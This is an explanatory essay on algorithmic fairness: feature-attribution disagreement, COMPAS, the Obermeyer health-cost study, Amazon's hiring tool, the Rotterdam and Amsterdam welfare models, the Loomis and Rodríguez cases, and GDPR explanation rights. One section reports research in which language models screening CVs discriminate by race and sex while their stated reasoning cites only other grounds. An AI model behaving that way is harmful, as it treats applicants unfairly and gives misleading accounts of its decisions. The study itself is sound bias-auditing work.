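- Gradient reports this rate directly.
- SmoothGrad averages it over copies of the case with random noise added.
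- Gradient × Input multiplies the rate by the input's value.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the rates along a straight path from a baseline case, such as one with every input at zero, to the case in question.

The methods often ranked the features differently. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the neural network's features were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, so features near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. Random error in the estimates can't be the main reason, because seven features have only 128 subsets, few enough for Krishna and colleagues to calculate the Shapley values exactly.

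Much of the disagreement was between two pairs of methods. Gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other, as did Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients, but each method disagreed strongly with both methods in the other pair, because the pairs measure different things. Suppose each prior offence adds 0.3 to a model's output. For a defendant with no prior offences, Gradient gives priors a score of 0.3, which is the effect of one further offence, while Gradient × Input gives them 0, which is the contribution of the offences on record.

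Practitioners didn't usually resolve disagreements this way. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had often run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In a separate study, they showed 25 participants pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. The most common reasons were that one method had better theory or a more recent paper behind it (33%), that one explanation matched intuition better (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). One participant noticed that Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might be a sign of biased data. Someone who looked only at another method's output might never have suspected this. Choosing by intuition is particularly risky in a bias audit, because an auditor who expects to find racial bias, or expects not to, can pick the method whose output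 fits that expectation.

Later work helps explain the disagreement. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) examines several causes, including the baseline, and notes that a feature can be relevant with one baseline and irrelevant with another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that most reported disagreements involve methods that compute different quantities, so nobody should expect them to match. It recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then comparing how they handle missing features, which is where the two Shapley calculations above differ. A disagreement that remains after these checks would mean that a method has a real defect.

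*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This might make explanations less confusing for practitioners, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about how a model works. Developers can also deliberately build biased models whose explanations hide the bias.

### What attributions can't reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that applies even when an analyst has chosen a method and calculated it perfectly. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its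 own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which people often cite as reasons to trust them.

Suppose a user wants to know whether slightly raising one feature would raise or lower the output. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for sufficiently flexible model classes, including neural networks of reasonable size, no way of reading a complete and linear attribution can guarantee a better answer than random guessing.

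A model with one input can show the problem. Suppose a lender's model uses only income to estimate the chance that an applicant will repay. It gives 0.2 at the baseline income of $20,000 and 0.7 for an applicant who earns $60,000. Completeness requires the attribution for income to be 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, whatever the model does between those incomes. In one model, the estimate might rise steadily from 0.2 to 0.7 and keep rising. In another, it might reach 0.8 at $50,000 and then decline, still falling as it passes 0.7 at $60,000. The attribution is 0.5 in both cases, but a small raise would increase the applicant's estimate under the first model and reduce it under the second.

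A feature can have zero attribution even when the output is highly sensitive to it near the case being explained, because its effects between the baseline and the case can cancel out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that inferred from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's overall survival result. That inference isn't valid in general. Someone checking for racial bias could make the same mistake with a proxy for race.

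The theorem concerns the worst case over every model in a class, so a particular trained model may behave better. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average across models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what to ask, then running the model many times with the relevant feature changed. For very small changes, the plain gradient is also reliable. This is good advice for a company auditing its own model, but the outsiders studying COMPAS couldn't follow it because they couldn't run the model.

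### Models short enough to read

Rudin would avoid these problems by using a model that people can read in the first place. An algorithm called CORELS produced the following list from the Broward County data:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
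- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the rule list that minimizes the share of training cases it gets wrong plus a penalty λ for each rule. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point to justify its inclusion. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but on these data CORELS took under a minute. Rudin reports that the list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS. Anyone can see from the list itself that it uses age, sex and prior offences but not race. A judge can also see what it leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS leaves this out too, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know that.

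Dressel and Farid made a similar comparison in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018) and found that a model using only age and prior record was about as accurate as COMPAS. equivant, the company behind COMPAS, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that COMPAS has six risk inputs, not 137, and that most of the questionnaire assesses people's needs. The correction is fair, although each input may combine many answers. Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questions that affect the violent recidivism score. equivant also suspected that Dressel and Farid had developed and tested their model on the same large sample, which can inflate accuracy. With two inputs and thousands of people, the inflation should be small. A more serious doubt is whether the model would work as well in another county.

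equivant's remaining argument was that equal accuracy confirmed how well COMPAS works. Equal accuracy may show that COMPAS is no worse than the alternatives, but it gives a county no reason to prefer a secret formula to one that fits on a card. It is also a low bar, given how little COMPAS improves on predicting no new arrest for anyone.

According to Rudin and colleagues, Chouldechova replied that transparency matters, but that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to detect in a simple model than in a black box. She added that simple statistics on outcomes have exposed clear unfairness in other systems. She seems right about the data, since even a published rule list depends on how evenly police recorded prior offences. Rudin and colleagues answered that interpretability has other benefits, such as making calculation errors easier to catch. They also doubted that ProPublica would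 have investigated COMPAS if everyone had known it was a simple function of age and criminal history.

The case for using simple models outside recidivism depends on the data. In experiments by Krishna and colleagues, logistic regression matched a neural network at predicting COMPAS risk groups (both 84% accurate) and beat one at predicting credit risk (74% against 70%). Both tasks used tables with at most twenty meaningful columns, and Rudin's case for simple models is strongest for this kind of data. It is weaker for images and text, where the only interpretable alternative may be much worse, though Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box in her own work on healthcare, criminal justice and finance.

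Simplifying a model can have drawbacks besides lower accuracy. Kleinberg and Mullainathan argued in 2019 that replacing a complex decision rule with a simple approximation can make decisions less fair. Rudin and colleagues replied that this assumes the complex rule is the right starting point. Many models often fit the same data about equally well, and a search among them may find one that is accurate, simple and fair. That is plausible for a table of criminal records, but such a model isn't guaranteed to exist for every dataset.

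The commercial obstacle is harder to dismiss. By Rudin's reading of Northpointe's documents, COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published it, so the formula is a black box only because it is a trade secret. Companies need to recover the cost of developing a model, and they may fear that people will learn to game a published one. Rudin thinks that a score people can game is usually badly designed, since actions that improve a well-designed credit score should also make someone a better borrower. That argument works better for credit than for a questionnaire that relies partly on what defendants choose to disclose about themselves.

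Rudin proposes that governments ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder rule would require vendors to report how accurate the best interpretable alternative is. She suggests paying developers a lump sum to make up for lost licence fees, and concedes that too broad a ban could drive companies away from useful work. Patents are another option, because they protect an invention in exchange for publishing it. In 2020 Rudin and colleagues reported that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent.

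## How models discriminate without being told to

A formula can treat racial groups unequally even if it leaves out race and has been published. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) distinguish the screener, the finished model that scores each applicant, from the trainer, the procedure that produces the screener from past data. Before the trainer can run, someone has to decide which outcome it should predict, which inputs it may use and which past cases it will learn from. They argue that any discrimination in the scores comes from choices like these, and that people can make most of them without intending to harm anyone. For example, a police department that predicts which recruits will make many arrests will hire different officers from one that predicts who will get on well with residents.

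### Predicting cost instead of illness

US health systems run care programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The study used the product's risk scores, medical records and insurance claims for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

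The software did not use race. Yet at the 97th percentile of its scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than white patients, who had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same priority.

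The cause was the target variable, the quantity a model is trained to predict. The developers had chosen each patient's medical costs in the following year, a reasonable stand-in for illness because sicker patients usually cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a model that predicted cost accurately would underestimate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including the difficulty of getting to appointments, distrust of the health system, and doctors who treat Black patients differently.

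As a prediction of cost, the score was fair by the standard Northpointe applied to COMPAS. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059, so a given score corresponded to roughly the same cost for both groups. An auditor who checked the scores only against cost would have passed the model. The researchers found the disparity by comparing the scores with illness, which the model was not trained to predict.

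They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target variable | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
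| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients among those the model flagged for the programme. It also made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than its white patients. A new target that combined predicted cost with predicted health cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers also ran a simulation in which they swapped healthier white patients for sicker Black ones until the patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, but it doesn't measure the effect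 of a new target.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from each band of scores, and the difference could be due to chance.

A feature attribution would probably not have exposed the problem either. It would have shown that the scores depended on diagnoses, medications and past costs, which all look like sensible signs of medical need. The researchers needed health records and had to know what the developers had trained the model to predict, so that they could compare the two.

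### Amazon's recruiting tool

Even a sensible target won't prevent discrimination if the past records are skewed. In 2014 a team at Amazon began building programs that gave job applicants between one and five stars, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. The programs learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). By 2015 the team had realised that the tool was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

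In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman explains that Amazon's tool marked down candidates whose CVs contained the word "women's" or who had attended certain women's colleges. Both were proxy features, inputs that carry information about a protected trait without naming it.

A shortage of women among past applicants isn't enough to produce this result. If 100 out of 1,000 men and 10 out of 100 women had succeeded, the word "women's" wouldn't help a model predict success, because a tenth of each group succeeded. The word would count against a candidate if women had succeeded less often than men, or if the programs scored CVs higher for resembling those of existing staff. Goodman describes the problem as one of resemblance. Adding more women to the data would help a model that rewards resemblance, but not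 one that has learned from prejudiced decisions.

Deleting the word "women's" would remove one proxy and leave others, such as the names of colleges. Hiding the protected trait can also make the bias worse. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a case where teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race than for equally able students of another. An admissions model that is given applicants' race may learn that students from the first group get better college grades than their letters suggest, and adjust its predictions. A model without that information can't make this correction. But US law often restricts the use of race, and it isn't clear that a college could lawfully use a model that includes it.

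Amazon's own specialists, who had access to both the tool and the applicants' CVs, noticed the bias. The public learned of it about three years later, and only because people who knew about the project talked to a reporter. According to the version of the story in Arab News (2018), the tool was also returning results almost at random when Amazon shut the project down.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

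From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Each year, the city investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Some had to produce bank statements, and investigators searched the homes of others. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how journalists at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analyzed how the model worked.

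The journalists took nearly two years to obtain the model. They sent requests to governments across Europe, and only Rotterdam handed over a trained model. The city refused to release the training data and sent charts of it instead, but the charts' source code contained the records. The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023) calls this a stroke of luck.

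The model had 315 inputs and combined 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions. That is too much for a person to follow, so the journalists experimented on it. They made two copies of the training data, set everyone's sex to "man" in one and "woman" in the other, and compared the scores. Outsiders could never do this with COMPAS. The journalists also compared the actual men and women in the data, whose scores also reflect other differences between them.

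The two comparisons could give different results. Actual women scored only 0.01 higher than men on a scale from 0 to 1, but changing only the sex field to female raised scores by almost 0.02, so women's other characteristics had hidden part of the effect. Actual parents were over-represented among the top tenth of scores by a factor of almost 1.7. When the journalists made everyone a parent of one child, the factor was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other characteristics parents tend to share.

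About 20 inputs concerned language, the strongest proxy for ethnicity the journalists found. Changing everyone's Dutch from good to poor in the data made them 2.22 times as likely to be in the top tenth. The Netherlands Institute of Human Rights considers selecting people by language indirect discrimination, and Rotterdam later acknowledged that its language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background.

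The training data were also flawed. About half of the people in them had broken the rules, compared with 21% of a random sample of recipients. The data included only 52 people under 27 instead of about 880, even though age affected the scores more than any other input. Some people had been added after random checks, and others after anonymous tips or campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. This mixture can create a false pattern. For example, if 20% of men and 20% of women commit fraud, but the city checks men at random and women only after tips, half of which prove correct, the records will show fraud by 20% of the men checked and 50% of the women.

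Decisions based on a model can also affect the data used to train the next version. Rotterdam retrained its model every year on data that included people whom earlier versions had selected. Braun and colleagues warn that this can create a feedback loop, in which suspicion of a group leads to more investigations, which produce more evidence against it.

The strength of such a feedback loop depends on what the city records. If it records only the fraud it finds, every extra check can make a group look more prone to fraud. Rotterdam also recorded investigations that found nothing, so fruitless checks on wrongly suspected women should have gradually weakened the false pattern. There would have been no such correction for people the model ignored, because fewer investigators would have looked at them. The journalists analysed only the version of the model used in 2020 and 2021, so they could show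 that the conditions for a loop existed but not how much it changed the scores.

The journalists in Rotterdam also lacked outcomes, because the city would not reveal which people in the data had committed fraud. They could show what raised a score but not whether the score was wrong, since they couldn't calculate false positive rates or check whether groups with higher scores broke the rules more often. For COMPAS, ProPublica had the outcomes but not the model.

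Rotterdam's code for the model included a script that tested whether it selected too many people of a particular age, sex, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. The city stopped using the model in 2021, after finding bias that it could not remove. External auditors had criticised the system, partly because residents couldn't tell whether it had flagged them, according to an account carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

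### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam set out to avoid these problems. Its model, Smart Check, flagged welfare applications for closer review. The city built it as an explainable boosting machine, which lets people see how each input affects the score. It had 15 inputs, none of which stated an applicant's sex or ethnic background. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city sent them at once. Privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned the totals.

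Totals for the first version show the same conflict between standards of fairness as the COMPAS figures.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the model was more likely to flag those who were not Dutch. However, its flags were more likely to be wrong when the applicant was Dutch. The figures imply that caseworkers had labelled about 60% of non-Dutch applicants' applications and 47% of Dutch applicants' as worth investigating.

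The city decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of all applicants in each group, because a needless investigation can do real harm. In training, it gave more weight to past cases where applicants with Western nationality had deserved investigation and less to those where they had not. It did the opposite for applicants with non-Western nationality. Before the change, the model wrongly flagged non-Western applicants almost twice as often as Western applicants. Afterwards the rates were almost equal, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

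Amsterdam then used the model on live applications from June to August 2023, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, but they were not much more likely to find a problem. The city abandoned it that November.

Lighthouse Reports could explain why the model flagged too many people. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants, so the cut-off was probably too low and would have been easy to raise. But neither the journalists nor the city could explain why the bias had changed direction. Different people may have applied that summer, or three months of data may have been too little to rule out chance, and group totals aren't enough to tell these possibilities apart.

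Smart Check is evidence that an explainable model can still be unfair. Its designers could see all 15 inputs and how each affected the score, and they knew some might act as proxies. But they discovered the reversal only by counting the errors on live applications.

### Language models that read CVs

When a company asks a general-purpose language model to screen CVs, the results can depend on applicants' race and sex even though the company didn't choose a target variable or collect past hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models the same CV under different names and compared how often the models recommended an interview. Every prompt included a warning against bias, in one of four wordings.

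With a simple prompt, the differences were about two percentage points or less. They grew when Karvonen and Marks added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. With details about Meta, Mistral Small 24B recommended Black candidates 11 points more often than white candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for brief reasoning removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also restricted recommendations to the top 10% of candidates. Newer models have since replaced these and may have different gaps.

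The largest average gap was 12 points. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, the opposite of the bias in Amazon's tool. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's description of its culture made little difference.

Karvonen and Marks found no sign of this bias in the models' stated reasoning, the text the models wrote while working towards an answer. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or sex as a reason. The researchers also examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's identity changed. It recommended interviewing one candidate, a military IT specialist called Tamika Williams, whose core skills it considered transferable. It rejected the same CV under the name Todd Baker, citing an outdated format and a lack of experience at modern technology companies.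 Each explanation is plausible by itself. The problem is visible only when the two are compared, because the model had noted similar weaknesses in Williams's application but had not treated them as decisive.

Removing names from CVs would not prevent this discrimination. Karvonen and Marks gave models anonymous CVs that listed membership of a college's alumni network. The open models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

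They had more success by changing the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. They ran each model on texts about people of different races and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, along which the activations vary with race. For every later input, they moved the activations v to the midpoint b between the groups:

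v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v · u measures how far v lies along the direction u, which has length one. If the averages for the two groups lie at 2 and 4, the midpoint is 3. A CV at 3.8 moves back by 0.8 and a CV at 2.1 moves forward by 0.9. Both end up at 3, so the model can no longer use that direction to distinguish them. Karvonen and Marks did the same for sex, at every layer of the network.

The edit cut the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than one. It also reduced the college effect, although the directions came from a separate set of artificial examples. This suggests that the models were inferring race from the colleges and not just judging their prestige.

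The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. It also raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted in the realistic setting from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but this one seems too large for that. Even if the race and sex gaps had both been 12 points, raising everyone to the level of the most favoured group would have increased the average by only 12 points, not 13.5. The edit probably changed something else about how this model judged CVs.

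Karvonen and Marks found a direction that carried the bias and a way to suppress it, but they didn't find what in the models' training had caused the bias.

### Whether algorithms make discrimination easier to prove

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. A manager accused of bias may lie, or may not know why one candidate seemed better than another. But developers have to specify what a model should predict before they can train it, and investigators can compare that choice with the company's other records. If a company says it trained its model to predict punctuality because it values punctuality most, but its performance reviews and promotions have never taken punctuality into account, the contradiction is evidence against it. Investigators can also retrain the model with a different target, or change one detail of an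 application and see whether the decision changes.

The argument depends on rules that make companies keep the training data and the objective and allow others to inspect them. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that without such rules, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), a legal paper, likewise argues that plaintiffs can identify proxies and measure their influence when they have access to the data. In the health-risk study, Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the objective and the outcomes, so they could identify the cause of the disparity and test a remedy. The two years of requests to European governments suggest that such access is rare.

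Kleinberg and colleagues are less convincing when they play down what happens inside the model, arguing that the screener can't add bias of its own once investigators have accounted for the outcome, the inputs and the training procedure. That may be true for the data developers used to build it, but a model can behave differently when the people it scores change. They acknowledge elsewhere that prediction depends on new cases resembling old ones, and Amsterdam's pilot suggests how much can go wrong when that isn't guaranteed. This is a reason to keep measuring outcomes after a model goes into use, even if someone inspected it thoroughly beforehand.

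Their argument also fits language models only in part. An employer can't identify the choice of target that made a general-purpose model prefer one candidate, and the training text is too large and varied to search for a biased hiring record. But anyone who can send the model a CV can test it for bias by changing the name and sending the CV again, which is much easier than testing a human manager. The test has to use the employer's real prompt, since small changes in wording made the gaps appear and disappear. Correcting the bias is harder than finding it. An employer can edit the activations of an open model, but a company that rents a closed one has to rely on the developer to correct it.

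## Contesting an automated decision: input errors, secrecy and rights to an explanation

A person who thinks their score is wrong has to show that it should have been different, without the thousands of scores that investigators can compare when looking for discrimination. To do that, they need to know what information the system used and how it combined it, or at least what change would have led to a different result. Defendants and job applicants often learn none of this.

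### Glenn Rodríguez and question 19

Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer who worked on criminal cases at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, described one such attempt in Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017). Glenn Rodríguez was in prison in New York State for taking part, at 16, in an armed robbery that left a car dealership employee dead. Twenty-six years later, he had a job and a home waiting for him and had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction. In July 2016, the parole board denied him parole, citing his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct".

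This score is separate from the COMPAS scores for reoffending. New York's version had two inputs: the prisoner's official disciplinary record and the answer to question 19, which asked the evaluator whether the person appeared to have notable disciplinary issues. Rodríguez's evaluator had ticked "yes".

Rodríguez couldn't see the formula, so he compared his form with those of other prisoners. One man's answers matched his on everything except question 19. Staff then reassessed another prisoner, changing only his answer to that question from "yes" to "no", and his score fell from 8 to 1. Because only one input had changed, this was better evidence of how COMPAS works than most outsiders have obtained. It doesn't prove that Rodríguez's score would have fallen as far, since the effect of one answer may depend on the others.

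In September a rehabilitation coordinator at the prison agreed in writing that the answer should change before Rodríguez's next hearing, but nobody redid the score. Rodríguez filed a formal grievance, and in January 2017 he went back to the board with the same high score. This time the board granted him parole, and he left prison in May.

Accounts of the case differ on what he lacked. In *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017), Wexler wrote that without the weights he could neither explain the error's effect nor persuade anyone to correct it. Rudin and colleagues also conclude that he needed the scoring method as well as the inputs. The longer account suggests a simpler remedy. He had already persuaded the coordinator, and staff could have changed the one answer and rerun the program without revealing a trade secret. The formula would still have helped, because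 he could have calculated the corrected score himself and taken it to the board.

A prisoner can disprove a wrong number of arrests by producing the record, but question 19 asked for an opinion, so neither seeing the formula nor rerunning it would have settled whether "yes" was the wrong answer. Rodríguez noticed that some men who had been violent within the past two years had low misconduct scores because their evaluators had ticked "no".

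### How often a form contains a mistake

Rudin and colleagues expect mistakes to be common in COMPAS data because the system collects so many answers. If 1% of entries are wrong, a form with 137 items contains about 1.4 errors on average. If errors occur independently, 25% of forms have none (0.99¹³⁷), 35% have exactly one and 40% have two or more. Rudin and colleagues' statement that a 1% error rate could put multiple errors on almost every person's form is therefore too strong.

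Many of these errors wouldn't affect a particular score. The violent score uses at most 26 of the questions, so at the same 1% error rate, up to 23% of defendants (1 − 0.99²⁶) would have a mistake in an answer that counts. The CORELS rule list uses only age, sex and number of prior offences, so the figure would be 3%. The 1% rate is assumed, but at any low rate, far fewer defendants would have errors in the answers used by the rule list.

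However, each mistake on a short form can matter more. Rudin and colleagues describe a California case in which someone typed a number much lower than the true one when entering a defendant's criminal history into a very simple scoring system. The defendant was released before trial and murdered a bystander.

Appeals correct only the errors that somebody notices and wants to correct, and people rarely appeal against a score that is too low. In the Broward County data, Rudin and colleagues found several people with long or serious criminal records and surprisingly low scores. One man whose record included cocaine trafficking and felony battery had a score of 1. They suspected that the data used for these scores had wrong or missing entries, but couldn't confirm this without the formula. Routine checks on the data are therefore needed even when people have a right to contest their scores.

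### State v. Loomis

In the month the parole board turned Rodríguez down, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) on whether a judge may use COMPAS in sentencing. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales.

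The report prepared for Loomis's sentencing warned that risk scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The judge still mentioned the score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision when ruling out probation. The sentences included six years of confinement.

Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process in three ways. He had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and he couldn't check the score's accuracy because its weights were secret. He also had a right to an individualized sentence, but the score described groups of people. Finally, COMPAS took his sex into account.

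The court rejected all three arguments. On accuracy, it noted that his report listed 21 questions with their answers, such as his number of earlier arrests, and that he could have challenged any wrong answers. That is a fair response to a complaint about wrong inputs, but it doesn't address his complaint about the weights. Rodríguez's experience also suggests that finding a wrong answer may do little to help someone who can't get the score recalculated.

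Loomis and the state disagreed about how the software used sex. Loomis said it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each man with other men. Anyone with the formula could have settled this, but the court ruled without finding out. It reasoned that using sex made the scores more accurate, because men reoffend more often than women, and that Loomis had not proved the judge relied on his sex.

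After Loomis challenged the sentence, the trial judge had also said that it would have been exactly the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this. A defendant can hardly disprove such a statement, because nobody can observe the sentence the judge would have given without COMPAS.

Judges in Wisconsin may therefore consider a COMPAS score, but they may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Nor may it be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. The court required reports containing a score to list these limits, together with five warnings:

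- The company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring.
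- Northpointe developed it to help a corrections department with treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The warnings give a judge reasons for caution but no way to act on them. Knowing that the weights are secret doesn't help a judge determine whether a defendant's score of 8 should have been a 5. Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, and they had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

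Courts can protect a trade secret without keeping it from the defence. Wexler recommends protective orders, which let a defendant's lawyers and experts examine a program but forbid them to share what they learn. The company behind TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA mixtures, has told courts that revealing its code would ruin it. Its main rival, STRmix, offers defendants its code under a protective order, and according to Washington Monthly it claimed 54% of the US market. In New York, a federal judge ordered the city to give one defendant the code of the city's own DNA program, and expert witnesses then found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors.

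### Explanations under European law

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) require an organisation that makes fully automated decisions about people to tell them so, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 15 entitles them to the same information on request, along with a copy of their data.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

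The word "solely" could have let credit agencies avoid the duty to explain by arguing that they only produce scores and that banks make the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. In a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court said that an insufficient SCHUFA score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If the court had ruled the other way, the duty to explain would have fallen on the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

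The ruling still doesn't cover scores that people weigh together with other evidence. An employer who looks at a score, a CV and an interview may owe no explanation of the score under these articles, even if it changed the outcome. The Wisconsin court allowed COMPAS on the condition that it wasn't decisive, and under the GDPR a similar condition could remove the right to an explanation.

The same EU court set out what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found she wasn't creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, sent her information that suggested her credit was very good and said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should get the formula, her value for each factor,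 and the ranges of data that were given the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The EU court held that CK had a right to an explanation of both the system and its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must explain its model even if the model is complex. The judges suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data.

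Rodríguez needed this last kind of explanation: what his score would have been with a "no" to question 19. A company can produce one for any black box by changing an input and running the model again. A feature attribution would be a poor substitute, since Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the popular kinds can't reliably show whether a small change would help someone. But the company chooses which changes to report. It could tell an applicant that a higher income would have been enough without mentioning that a different address would have been too. That applicant would have no reason to suspect that the model uses neighbourhood as a proxy for ethnicity.

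What the company told CK didn't fit the decision, so her case also shows why someone has to check the explanation. If a company says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. The judges ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was involved. An authority with the real formula can test whether a short explanation matches it, which the person who receives the explanation usually can't do.

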